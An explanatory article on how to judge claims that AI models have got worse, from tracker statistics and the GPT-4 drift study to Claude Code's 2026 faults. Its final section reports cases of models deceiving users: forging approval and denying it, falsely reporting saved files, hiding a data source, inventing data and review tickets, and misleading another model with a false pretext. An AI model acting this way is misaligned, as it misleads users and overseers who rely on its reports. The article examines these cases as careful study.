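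In late January 2026 the tracker reported a pass rate of 54% over the previous month's 655 runs, against a baseline of 58%. If the true pass rate was exactly 58%, chance alone would move the average of 655 runs by 3.8 points or more about one time in twenty. The 4-point fall is slightly larger than that 3.8-point threshold.

But the baseline was also a measurement. If it too came from 655 runs, the margin for the difference between the two figures is 5.4 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 1. For a 4-point fall to count as significant by this method, the baseline would have to rest on several thousand runs, which would take months at 50 a day. Marginlab seems to have treated its baseline as exact. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, an account from later in 2026, gives the tracker's thresholds for a significant change as 13.8 points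 for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The simple formula gives about 14, 5.2 and 2.6 even without allowing for an uncertain baseline, so the thresholds for the longer periods were, if anything, too low.

The margin of 5.4 points for the difference between two sets of 655 runs may be too wide. The formula assumes that every run has the same chance of passing, but the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. If the same 50 tasks come up every day, the daily score varies less than the formula assumes. In Ben Sghaier and colleagues' tests of Qwen Code, about one task in eight had a different result on a second run. If Claude Code was equally consistent, the margin would be about 2.7 points, and a fall of 4 points would be hard to explain by luck. However, server trouble can affect all of one day's tasks together, so 655 runs provide less evidence than 655 independent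 results would.

Comparing each task's results before and after the supposed decline would be a better test than comparing two averages. Without that comparison, the January result was a reason to investigate but weak evidence that Claude Code had got worse. An Anthropic engineer said the company had found a harness fault that was introduced on 26 January and removed two days later. If the fault affected three daily runs, it would have to have lowered each run's score by about 17 points to account for the whole fall.

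Frequent checking also produces false alarms. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, gives each model version its own baseline, the median of its first 14 days, which was about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. This is sensible, because a single baseline for both would hide a decline in the better model. Brown then says that Claude Code had really been getting worse over the past week, but the only recent figure in the post is that day's 52%, which is 13 points below the Opus 4.7 baseline. With 50 tasks, luck alone would move the score that far up or down about one day in twenty, so 95 daily checks should produce two or three false alarms about a decline. An average of 52% over the whole week would be much stronger evidence. Brown also sells a service for switching between models, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

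AI Stupid Level (2026), another tracker, uses the Page-Hinkley method, which adds up small shortfalls over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. This helps detect a slow decline in which no single day looks unusual. On 13 November 2026, the tracker reported no sustained decline in Claude Opus 5. It had only 50 to 52 days of results on its current tests, so it could not rule out an earlier decline.

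A pass rate also misses much of what programmers complain about. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, had four maintainers review 296 code changes written by AI. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four would have rejected many of the changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. A model could therefore start writing messier code without Marginlab's figures falling.

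### What the GPT-4 test measured

In July 2023, after months of complaints from users that GPT-4 had declined, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the model on several kinds of task. The June version was much worse at recognising prime numbers and at producing code that would run, which seemed to prove the users right. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some enthusiasts took the study as confirmation of their own experience, and some news reports declared that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

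The prime number test was flawed because all 500 of its numbers were prime. For their reply in AI as Normal Technology, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. On a test that contains only primes, the March version therefore scores high and the June version scores close to zero, although neither did the division needed to check the numbers.

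Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results differ largely because the teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. The revised paper drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called numbers with those endings composite and all the rest prime would score about 84%, so the March version's score is no evidence that it did more than that, though it may have.

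However, the June version had stopped writing out its reasoning, even though the researchers had asked for it step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It answered "composite" almost every time, so it no longer benefited from even the easy checks.

The fall in GPT-4's coding score was mostly due to formatting. The researchers sent its answers to 50 easy programming problems straight to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% in March and 10% in June. The June version had started to put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window, and the judge could not run code with those marks. Once the researchers removed them, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March. Formatting also contributed to a rise in GPT-4's score on questions that required searching Wikipedia, from 1.2% to 37.8%. The March version had sometimes found the right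 answer but written it in a form the surrounding software could not read.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular request). They found evidence of changed behaviour but none of lost capability. They add that this is little comfort to users, who may have spent weeks finding prompts that work. Company software that directly ran code GPT-4 wrote broke in June, and the people who complained about that were right. But Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say" whether GPT-4 was worse overall.

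The paper also measured how much the answers varied by chance, which every test of decline should do. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older model, for its opinion on 1,506 survey questions, and 27% of the answers differed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, the March version's answers changed on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7.0%, so chance could explain only part of the difference between versions.

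### Feeling faster while working slower

People can misjudge how much a model helps them even when they have used it for months. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. Each listed real tasks in a large software project that they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

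The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a cut of 20%. In fact the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Screen recordings showed the programmers spending less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible.

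The programmers recorded the time for each task themselves, and those records contradicted their overall impression. They also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. A user who notes when each task starts and ends therefore gives better evidence than the same user looking back over a month.

The trial compared working with AI and working without it, so it doesn't show directly that people misjudge changes between versions of a model. Comparing versions is probably harder, because weeks may separate them and the user's work has changed too. A user could also miss a real decline for the same reasons.

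The 19% figure is now old, and it was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying it to smaller or less familiar projects. From August 2025 METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part before. METR (2026) reported that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers (interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated an overall saving of 6%.

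METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many programmers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which they could not use AI. METR also had trouble measuring time when people ran several agents at once. It believes AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much.

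Users' own estimates are far higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Some of the gap may be real, since the experiment missed many of the keenest users. But METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI had increased the value of their work, and METR suspects that they were thinking of the earlier trial.

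### A blind comparison for one user

A user who still has access to both versions can test whether they differ without relying on memory:

1. Choose 20 tasks from ordinary work before seeing any results, including the kind that seemed to go wrong.
2. Run each task once with each version, in a fresh session with the same harness, settings and files.
3. Have a friend or a small program remove version names and dates, then toss a coin to decide the order of each pair.
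4. For each pair, write down which output came from the older version and, separately, which is better.
5. Check the answers only after finishing all 20.

Someone guessing will identify 15 or more of the 20 pairs correctly about 2% of the time, and 14 or more nearly 6% of the time, so the user should choose the pass mark beforehand. As in the hypersensitivity studies, the user should start with a practice round with the labels visible.

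The user also records which output in each pair is better, because telling two versions apart doesn't show that one is worse. Anyone could have identified the June version of GPT-4 by its four-character answers, for example. If the two versions are equally good, the chance of preferring the older one in 15 or more pairs is again about 2%.

A low score doesn't prove that the versions are the same. A person who can tell them apart three times out of four will get 15 or more right in only 62% of such tests, and may need 40 or 50 pairs to show the difference. A high score can also mislead when many people take the test. If 50 users run it on two identical versions, there is a 65% chance that at least one will get 15 or more right, and that person is the most likely to post about it. Anyone who gets a high score should repeat the test with 20 new tasks before anyone relies on the result.

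Often the company has already withdrawn the older version, so the user can compare only with saved outputs, and people tend to save the good ones. Suppose a model has a 58% chance of success on each attempt at any task, and a user reruns only the tasks it got right last month. The score will fall from 100% to about 58% even if the model hasn't changed. To avoid this, a user can run a fixed set of ordinary tasks while the model seems to be working well, and keep every output, including the failures.

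## Worked example: the complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026

In late summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse. Both times Anthropic later published an account of what had gone wrong, so we can compare the complaints with what the engineers found. Something had broken both times, but the best-documented complaint in 2026 described a decline that had mostly happened before any of the changes Anthropic blamed.

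### Three faults in August 2025

From 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version that could read much longer texts. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), a routine change on 29 August to how the company spread work across its servers made this error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

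Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The other was in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. It sometimes made the system discard the most likely next piece of text. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault. Engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

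Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's next messages usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. If each message had been routed independently, even the 0.8% rate would have affected about 80% of people who sent 200 messages, most of them only once or twice. Because the misrouting persisted, some of the affected users probably had one bad answer after another while their colleagues saw nothing wrong.

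Anthropic's evaluations missed all three faults. Willison's *A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes one reason the company gave: "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that scores only the finished task can therefore pass a model that made mistakes along the way. Privacy rules also stopped engineers from reading most conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. The three faults also had different symptoms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

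Users could have narrowed down the cause by sending the same requests through another supplier. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude, and the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon and less than 0.0004% through Google. Someone who kept getting bad answers from Anthropic could have seen better ones through Google.

Anthropic confirmed two of the faults on 9 September in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to find them. It also denied ever lowering quality on purpose to cope with demand. It promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was surprised that the published check for the compiler fault only printed its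 results and did not pass or fail automatically.

### The complaint from AMD

Complaints started again in early March 2026, mostly about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed an issue on Claude Code's public bug tracker, calling the product unusable for complex engineering. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the issue drew more than 2,200 reactions within days.

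The issue contained far more data than most complaints. It was based on the logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions between 30 January and 1 April. The logs included 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command, and 17,871 blocks of the reasoning that Claude writes before it acts. The most widely repeated finding was that Claude read 6.6 files for every edit in early February, but only 2.0 in March.

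Most coverage, including InfoQ (2026), credited the analysis to Laurenzo. But the programmer Ben Vanik published the same analysis from his own account as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), and introduced it as "Produced by claude based on my extensive data". In the thread *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks* on the programmers' forum Hacker News, someone posting as noxa linked to Vanik's files and also claimed to be the author. The analysis ends with a note in Claude's voice asking Anthropic to give Claude back its ability to think. So it seems that Laurenzo filed the complaint, Vanik supplied the logs and Claude wrote the analysis.

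The 234,760 tool calls are a large sample of how Claude behaved for Vanik on four of his projects, but as evidence about Claude's users in general, they are a sample of one person. Several people in the thread also objected that a model accused of careless work should not be auditing itself. But anyone can check the arithmetic where it is shown, and some of it is wrong.

### Fewer reads before each edit

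The number of reads per edit is one of the better measures in the analysis, because it counts what Claude did rather than how users felt about it. It averaged 6.6 from 30 January to 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 from 8 to 23 March. More than four-fifths of the fall therefore happened before 8 March, the start date given in the analysis for the regression. The weekly ratio nearly halved from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February.

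The early figure is based on far fewer edits than the later ones. The analysis counts 72 edits in the first fortnight, or 6.2% of the total, in which Claude had not recently read the file it was changing. That implies about 1,160 edits in all, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. The ratio was 21.8 in the last days of January, three times as high as in any later week. A programmer starting on unfamiliar code reads a lot and changes little, and an agent may do the same, so part of the fall could reflect a project moving from reading code to writing it.

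Vanik was also working differently by March. In February he had run one to three sessions at a time. After that went well, he expanded to between five and more than ten, across ten projects, with some agents starting others to do research for them. The analysis acknowledges this but still attributes most of the trouble to the model. A commenter called woah suggested instead that the code might have become too tangled for any model to maintain, because Vanik's agents had added 191,000 lines in a single weekend. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving Claude one of February's tasks again, in a copy of the project saved at the time and with only one session running.

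The claims about waste are weaker still. According to the analysis, requests to Anthropic's servers rose 80-fold, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, although Vanik typed about as many prompts in both months. But he typed 5,608 prompts in February, and each prompt normally needs at least one request, so February's count must be missing most of its requests. A reported 122-fold rise in estimated cost depends on the same records, so both increases should be ignored.

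### The phrase filter

Vanik had written a small program that searched the end of Claude's work for phrases such as "should I continue" and "known issue". When it found one, it blocked Claude from finishing and sent it an instruction to continue. According to the analysis, the program did this 173 times after 8 March and never before, and Anthropic could use such counts as an early warning.

The comparison is circular because Vanik built the filter from the failures it later counted, adding each phrase after an incident in which Claude had tried to stop. The filter could not have been triggered before he installed it. Even if he had run it over February's logs, phrases chosen from March's failures would match more often in March, because Claude may have made excuses in different words a month earlier. The filter would also catch harmless uses of some phrases, such as "I fixed an existing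 bug".

The totals do not agree either. The analysis reports 173 cases, but its five categories add up to 149 and its daily counts add up to 176. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall result, but they suggest that nobody checked the sums before publication. For a fairer count, Vanik could have collected phrases from both months, run the filter over all the logs, and had someone judge a sample of the matches without seeing the dates.

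Other measures in the analysis describe Vanik more than Claude. The share of his prompts with signs of frustration rose from 5.8% to 9.8%, and he wrote "please" half as often. Another user, didgeoridoo, found that his swearing per message had doubled in a week and concluded, "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has." Vanik's interruptions of Claude are somewhat better evidence, since each marks a moment when he thought he saw a mistake. They rose from 0.9 per 1,000 tool calls in early February to 5.9 in mid-March and 11.4 in the last nine days.

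### Reasoning that users could no longer see

Between 5 and 12 March, Claude Code gradually stopped showing users the text of Claude's reasoning. Vanik believed that Anthropic had cut the reasoning and then hidden it so that nobody would notice.

The analysis estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the signature, a string of characters attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, the correlation between signature length and text length was 0.971. This is a clever way around the missing data, but it assumes that the relationship stayed the same after the text disappeared, which only Anthropic could check.

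Even if that assumption is right, the estimates do not fit the idea that hiding the text reduced the reasoning, because the blocks had already shrunk by then, as Vanik pointed out. The typical block fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 later that month and 560 in the first days of March, and was about 600 once all the text was hidden. The order of events doesn't show that Anthropic hid the text to conceal the drop.

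Shorter blocks may not mean less reasoning in total. In February Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each step. A model that thinks briefly before each of 20 actions could do as much reasoning overall as one that thinks at length only before the first, but in shorter blocks. The analysis gives the length of a typical block but not the total reasoning per task.

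It also claims that Claude reasoned less when the servers were busy. Before the text disappeared, the typical signature was 2.6 times as long in the best hour of the day as in the worst, and afterwards it was 8.8 times as long. But the best hour afterwards was one in the morning, for which Vanik had only 13 blocks. Without that hour and six in the morning, which had 50, the ratio falls back to 2.6. The analysis also names five in the afternoon as the worst hour, although its table has a lower figure for seven in the evening. So these logs are not evidence that Anthropic was rationing reasoning by the hour.

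### Cherny's replies

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, answered on the bug tracker and Hacker News on 6 April. He said that hiding the reasoning text had no effect on the reasoning itself. He added that if Claude had analysed the logs, it might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He named two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning: adaptive thinking, which became the default on 9 February with the new model Opus 4.6, and a lower default for reasoning effort, which he dated to 3 March. He called the lower setting a "sweet spot" for most users, explained how to raise it, and said that Anthropic would try a higher default for business customers. Anthropic closed the issue.

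Vanik had already said that he was running Claude at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off. If those settings worked and he had used them throughout, neither of Cherny's two changes could explain his results. He did not say when he had chosen the settings.

Some hours later Cherny, posting as bcherny, reported on five transcripts that another user had submitted through the feedback command. He said every request in them had used high effort, so the new default was not the cause. Claude had invented several facts, including a version number and a list of software packages. It had done no reasoning on exactly the turns where it invented them, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off while his colleagues investigated.

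The five transcripts moved the investigation further than Vanik's thousands of sessions had, because engineers could look up what happened on each turn. But they were selected failures. To find out how much skipped reasoning matters, Anthropic would also need to count the turns on which Claude skipped reasoning and was still right, which may be common because simple requests need little thought. Users who tried Cherny's suggestion disagreed about the result. One called the difference huge, while the person who had sent in the transcripts changed the setting, got similar mistakes and posted three more examples. None of them had compared the settings blind.

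### Users who noticed nothing

Many people in the Hacker News thread used Claude Code heavily and had seen no decline. One of them, afro88, worked in a team that made Claude research and plan each task before editing, with a person reviewing every step. He thought this explained the difference, because it forced Claude to do what Vanik said it had stopped doing. This is plausible, and if he was right, people who supervise an agent closely may not notice a fault that causes serious problems for people who leave it to work alone. But careful users may also have given Claude easier tasks.

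The most useful of these comments came from jp57, who used Opus 4.6 through a different harness, Roo Code, and had noticed no decline, while colleagues using Claude Code complained that it had become stupid. This was only one office, but the difference suggested that the problem was in Claude Code itself. However, other users reported the same bad habits outside Claude Code, one in Microsoft's Copilot and another in a home-made assistant on Telegram.

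Two commenters noted that Marginlab's daily test, whose limits are described above, was showing nothing unusual. Another, data-ottawa, had used AI models to review 118 of his conversations since 6 March and found signs of frustration at the end of 43% of his sessions. He had no figure from before March, so the 43% figure could not show a decline.

Most users were in the same position. Vanik said that Claude Code deletes its logs after 20 days unless the user changes a setting, which left anyone who had not made backups with "only memories to go off of".

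Journalists also reported measurements that were weaker evidence of a decline than they seemed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. But the figures for two older Claude models were 51% and 50%, so the tests didn't show a decline, and Opus 4.7 came out only in mid-April. Nolan also reports that the head of another security company, TrustedSec, had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but doesn't say how much code the measurement covered or how the company scored it.

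### Three causes, on three schedules

On 23 April Anthropic published its own findings. It traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, and said these had not affected developers who called the model directly through the API.

The first was the default for reasoning effort, which Anthropic lowered from high to medium on 4 March. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made Claude slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change in a message inside the program, and most of them stayed on medium. It reversed the change on 7 April, the day after Cherny defended it, and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

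The second change, made on 26 March, contained a bug. Anthropic altered Claude Code to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, to make resuming quicker and cheaper. Instead, the program kept deleting the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude could still see what it had done but less and less of why, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. The deletions also prevented Anthropic's servers from reusing work saved from earlier turns, which the company thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

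The last change came with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. This model tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After more complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the limits lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew them on 20 April. Anthropic does not say how many tasks that evaluation contained, so the drop could be due to chance, though this is less likely because it appeared in both models.

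The three changes overlapped only in part and affected different people, so users comparing their experiences would have described different problems on different dates. Anthropic says it began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its employees were often using different versions of Claude Code from the public.

Given these dates, the changes cannot explain most of what Vanik found. The word limits came two weeks after his logs ended. The lower default should not have affected him, because he had set effort to the maximum. The memory bug was present for only the last seven of his 62 days. His figures did get worse at about that time, with nearly twice as many interruptions and more passages in which Claude contradicted itself. The bug could explain this, but so could a user running out of patience.

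The memory bug better fits the complaint of Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted him in mid-April. He had found Claude "extremely sloppy" for two weeks, making repeated mistakes and ignoring instructions, even though he had set effort to the maximum.

### What users got right and wrong

| Users' claim | Verdict | Main evidence |
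|---|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse in March and April | Right | Anthropic confirmed three harmful changes |
| Claude forgot what it was doing and repeated itself | Right | The memory bug, from 26 March to 10 April |
| Usage limits ran out too soon | Probably right | Anthropic thinks the memory bug was responsible |
| Hiding the reasoning text reduced the reasoning | Probably wrong | Vanik's estimates were no lower afterwards |
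| Claude reasoned less at busy times | Unsupported | The pattern depends on two hours with few data |
| Anthropic had secretly weakened the model itself | Unsupported | The confirmed faults were all in the surrounding software |
| Anthropic was saving computing power | Unresolved | The changes were meant to save time or text, but a shortage may not have been the reason |
| Adaptive thinking skipped reasoning that Claude needed | Unresolved | Five transcripts fit the claim, and the April findings do not mention it |
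| The decline began in mid-February | Unresolved | Vanik's logs show it, before any of the three changes |

The last row matters most for judging the analysis, and the new model may be the most likely explanation. Opus 4.6 was released during Vanik's two-week baseline, and his analysis does not separate sessions by model. Several people in the thread said they had gone back to Opus 4.5 because its successor acted before it understood what they wanted. Some of them were using other companies' harnesses, so changes to Claude Code could not have been the cause for them. If Opus 4.6 reads less before it edits, Vanik's work really did suffer in February, but not because anything had broken. Adaptive thinking was introduced at the same time and might have had the same effect, unless he had already turned it off. His switch to many parallel sessions probably came too late to explain the mid-month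 drop, though it may have contributed to the later decline.

Anyone with access to both models could test this by running them on the same saved projects and tasks, one session at a time and with a fixed amount of reasoning, and counting the reads before each edit. If Opus 4.5 made about twice as many reads before each edit as Opus 4.6, the new model would account for most of what Vanik saw in February.

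Motive is harder to settle from outside. Anthropic wrote in April that "We never intentionally degrade our models", and the memory bug was plainly an accident. But the company had deliberately lowered the default effort setting, knowing that this made Claude slightly less capable. Users and Anthropic can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether this was degradation, because the weights stayed the same and only a setting changed. Anthropic also told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, so it may have lowered the default to economise. But long waits and complaints about usage limits were also real, and could have led to the same decision.

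### Why the denials made people angry

Users were angry about Anthropic's replies as well as the faults. Many of those Nolan quotes said the company had gaslit them, making them doubt what they could see for themselves. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, complained that people made you "start questioning the quality of your own work". Some of this doubt came from other users. One wrote on Hacker News that people on Reddit had been mocking his complaints for days, and that seeing Vanik's logs was "a huge relief".

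Gaslighting is normally deliberate, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests that Cherny knew about the memory bug on 6 April. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug four days after his reply. A commenter called kenmacd pointed out that Cherny's two answers were hours apart and that new evidence had arrived between them, so they did not necessarily conflict.

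Closing the issue was still a mistake. Cherny had a good answer to Vanik's explanation, which was that hidden text is not missing reasoning, but it did not address the complaint that Claude was working badly. Within hours he was looking into a possible fault, but in a comment that most people following the issue would never see, and the issue stayed closed. Anthropic could truthfully have said that it doubted Vanik's explanation, had not yet accounted for the behaviour and wanted more transcripts, which would have told users what to send.

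The delay in publishing a full account made things worse. The technology executive Rajesh Jethwa told LeadDev that it appeared about seven weeks after the first change. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and others no longer believed what the company told them. After the account came out, one customer wrote that Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days, although Anthropic had withdrawn the last of the three changes on 20 April. That customer may have run into an undiscovered fault, had bad luck, or come to expect problems.

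### What Anthropic changed

The tests that Anthropic promised in 2025 did not catch the faults of 2026, which were in the harness rather than on the servers. In April the company made new promises, including that more of its staff would use exactly the version of Claude Code that customers have. It would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and engineers would test the effect of each line. Any change that might make Claude less capable would also get a longer trial and a gradual release. The company reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain its decisions.

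Anthropic also tried using AI to review the code change that had caused the memory bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew the change was faulty, and it does not say how often the same review would flag sound changes.

The company said that users who had sent reports through the feedback command, or had posted "specific, reproducible examples online", had ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems.

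More disputes followed later in 2026. On 10 June, Fortune reported in a headline that critics were accusing Anthropic of "secret sabotage" because its new model, Claude Fable 5, silently limited what it would do for AI researchers and developers. Unlike the spring complaints, this one concerned a restriction rather than an accident, and measuring the model's quality could not show whether the restriction was justified.

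Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and by the next day some paying users were calling it a regression. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collects their comments from Hacker News. The site exists to document AI's failings, though it notes that other users defended the model. One day was hardly enough time to compare the model properly with the previous version. But a transcript of a single session would be enough to check one of the complaints, which was that an Opus model had run a set of tests and missed the failures because it searched the results for the word "PASS".

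## Judging reports that a model deceived its user

In January 2026 the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article and name its five worst typos. Claude listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the typos uncorrected. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude answered that Dwyer had written that message. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) says Claude "gaslit me completely".

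The screenshots are consistent with two explanations. Claude may have forged approval from its user, Dwyer, and then lied about it, or the software may have mislabelled Claude's own words as Dwyer's, in which case Claude was only repeating what it had been given.

### What "it lied to me" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
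|---|---|
| The model said something false | A reliable check of the fact |
| It gave a false account of its own actions | The full log of its actions, and a list of the tools it had |
| It had information that contradicted what it said | Reasoning or tool results from before the statement |
| It used the falsehood to pursue a hidden goal | Repeated tests in which the falsehood appears when it helps that goal and disappears when it doesn't |

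*Scheming in the wild*, a study of user reports by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, contains examples of most of these. Claude Opus 4.6 told one user that it had saved some files to disk. The user asked it twice to check, and it repeated that it had saved them. The material existed only in the conversation, and was lost when the harness shortened the conversation to make room. A log with no command to save a file would prove that the claim was false, but not that Claude had anything to gain by it or had checked before answering.

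In another case, Gemini mentioned that a user had worked with Alembic, a database tool. When the user asked how it knew, Gemini said it had made a logical inference. Its visible reasoning showed that it had taken the fact from stored personal details and had planned to conceal this. That is much better evidence of deception. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a UK AI Security Institute critique of scheming research, says that a deceiver must mislead someone with false information while privately holding an accurate picture of the facts. Visible reasoning is the closest thing to such a picture that a user can read, although it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

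A model can say something false in pursuit of a goal that isn't hidden. Claude Code was trying to get a video transcribed for its user, but Gemini refused to do it. Claude rewrote the request to say that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. Claude misled Gemini to do what the user had asked.

### Why a confession settles little

People who catch a model in a falsehood often ask it why it lied and post the reply as proof. But a model produces that reply as it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation in a likely way, and an apology is a likely response to an accusation. One agent in the study, CofounderGPT, kept saying that it had fixed a dashboard, and it invented data to make the fix appear to work. It later said it did this "so you'd stop being angry". The invented data are good evidence that the agent gave a false account of the fix.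 Its explanation might be true, or it might just be a likely reply to an angry person.

The model may also lack the information it needs to explain itself. Some products remove a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so when the user asks about that reasoning, the model can use only the visible messages to answer. A denial of deception is therefore also weak evidence.

Training can make confessions more useful. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 trained this way, on five tests of whether it stated invented information as fact. The model invented information and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and invented information without admitting it in only 2.9%. In another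 11%, it confessed to inventing something when it had not, so more than a fifth of its confessions were false even though OpenAI had trained it to confess accurately. The method also cannot reveal mistakes that the model doesn't recognise as mistakes. An ordinary model facing an angry user has had no such training, and the user's question usually suggests the answer.

Some of the incidents in *Scheming in the wild* depend more than others on the model's confession. One agent recommended a design that kept it in charge of coordinating the work, and when the user confronted it, it admitted to a "control bias". Without that admission, the case would show only that the user disagreed with a piece of technical advice. Grok told another user for months that human teams were reviewing his or her edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, and supplied ticket numbers. Grok had no access to any such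 system, so the case would be just as strong if it had never admitted anything.

### Collecting 698 incidents from X

In the study, published in April 2026, Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs investigated whether behaviour that researchers had seen in experiments also occurs in ordinary use. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception, disobedience or alarm, and kept only those with an image or a link to a shared chat. This gave them 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

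A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, then discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. These were posts, although the paper's summary calls them "transcripts", and most contained no credible incident.

Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts and their images, and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. A post with no transcript was supposed to score 0. A score of 5 required clear evidence of behaviour that was less plausibly explained as an ordinary error, and 9 required unambiguous proof of something serious, strategic and covert. 895 posts scored 5 or more, and merging duplicates reduced these to 698 incidents. Of those, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The researchers themselves read the highest-scoring cases and others with particularly interesting behaviour, and looked into the background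 of some.

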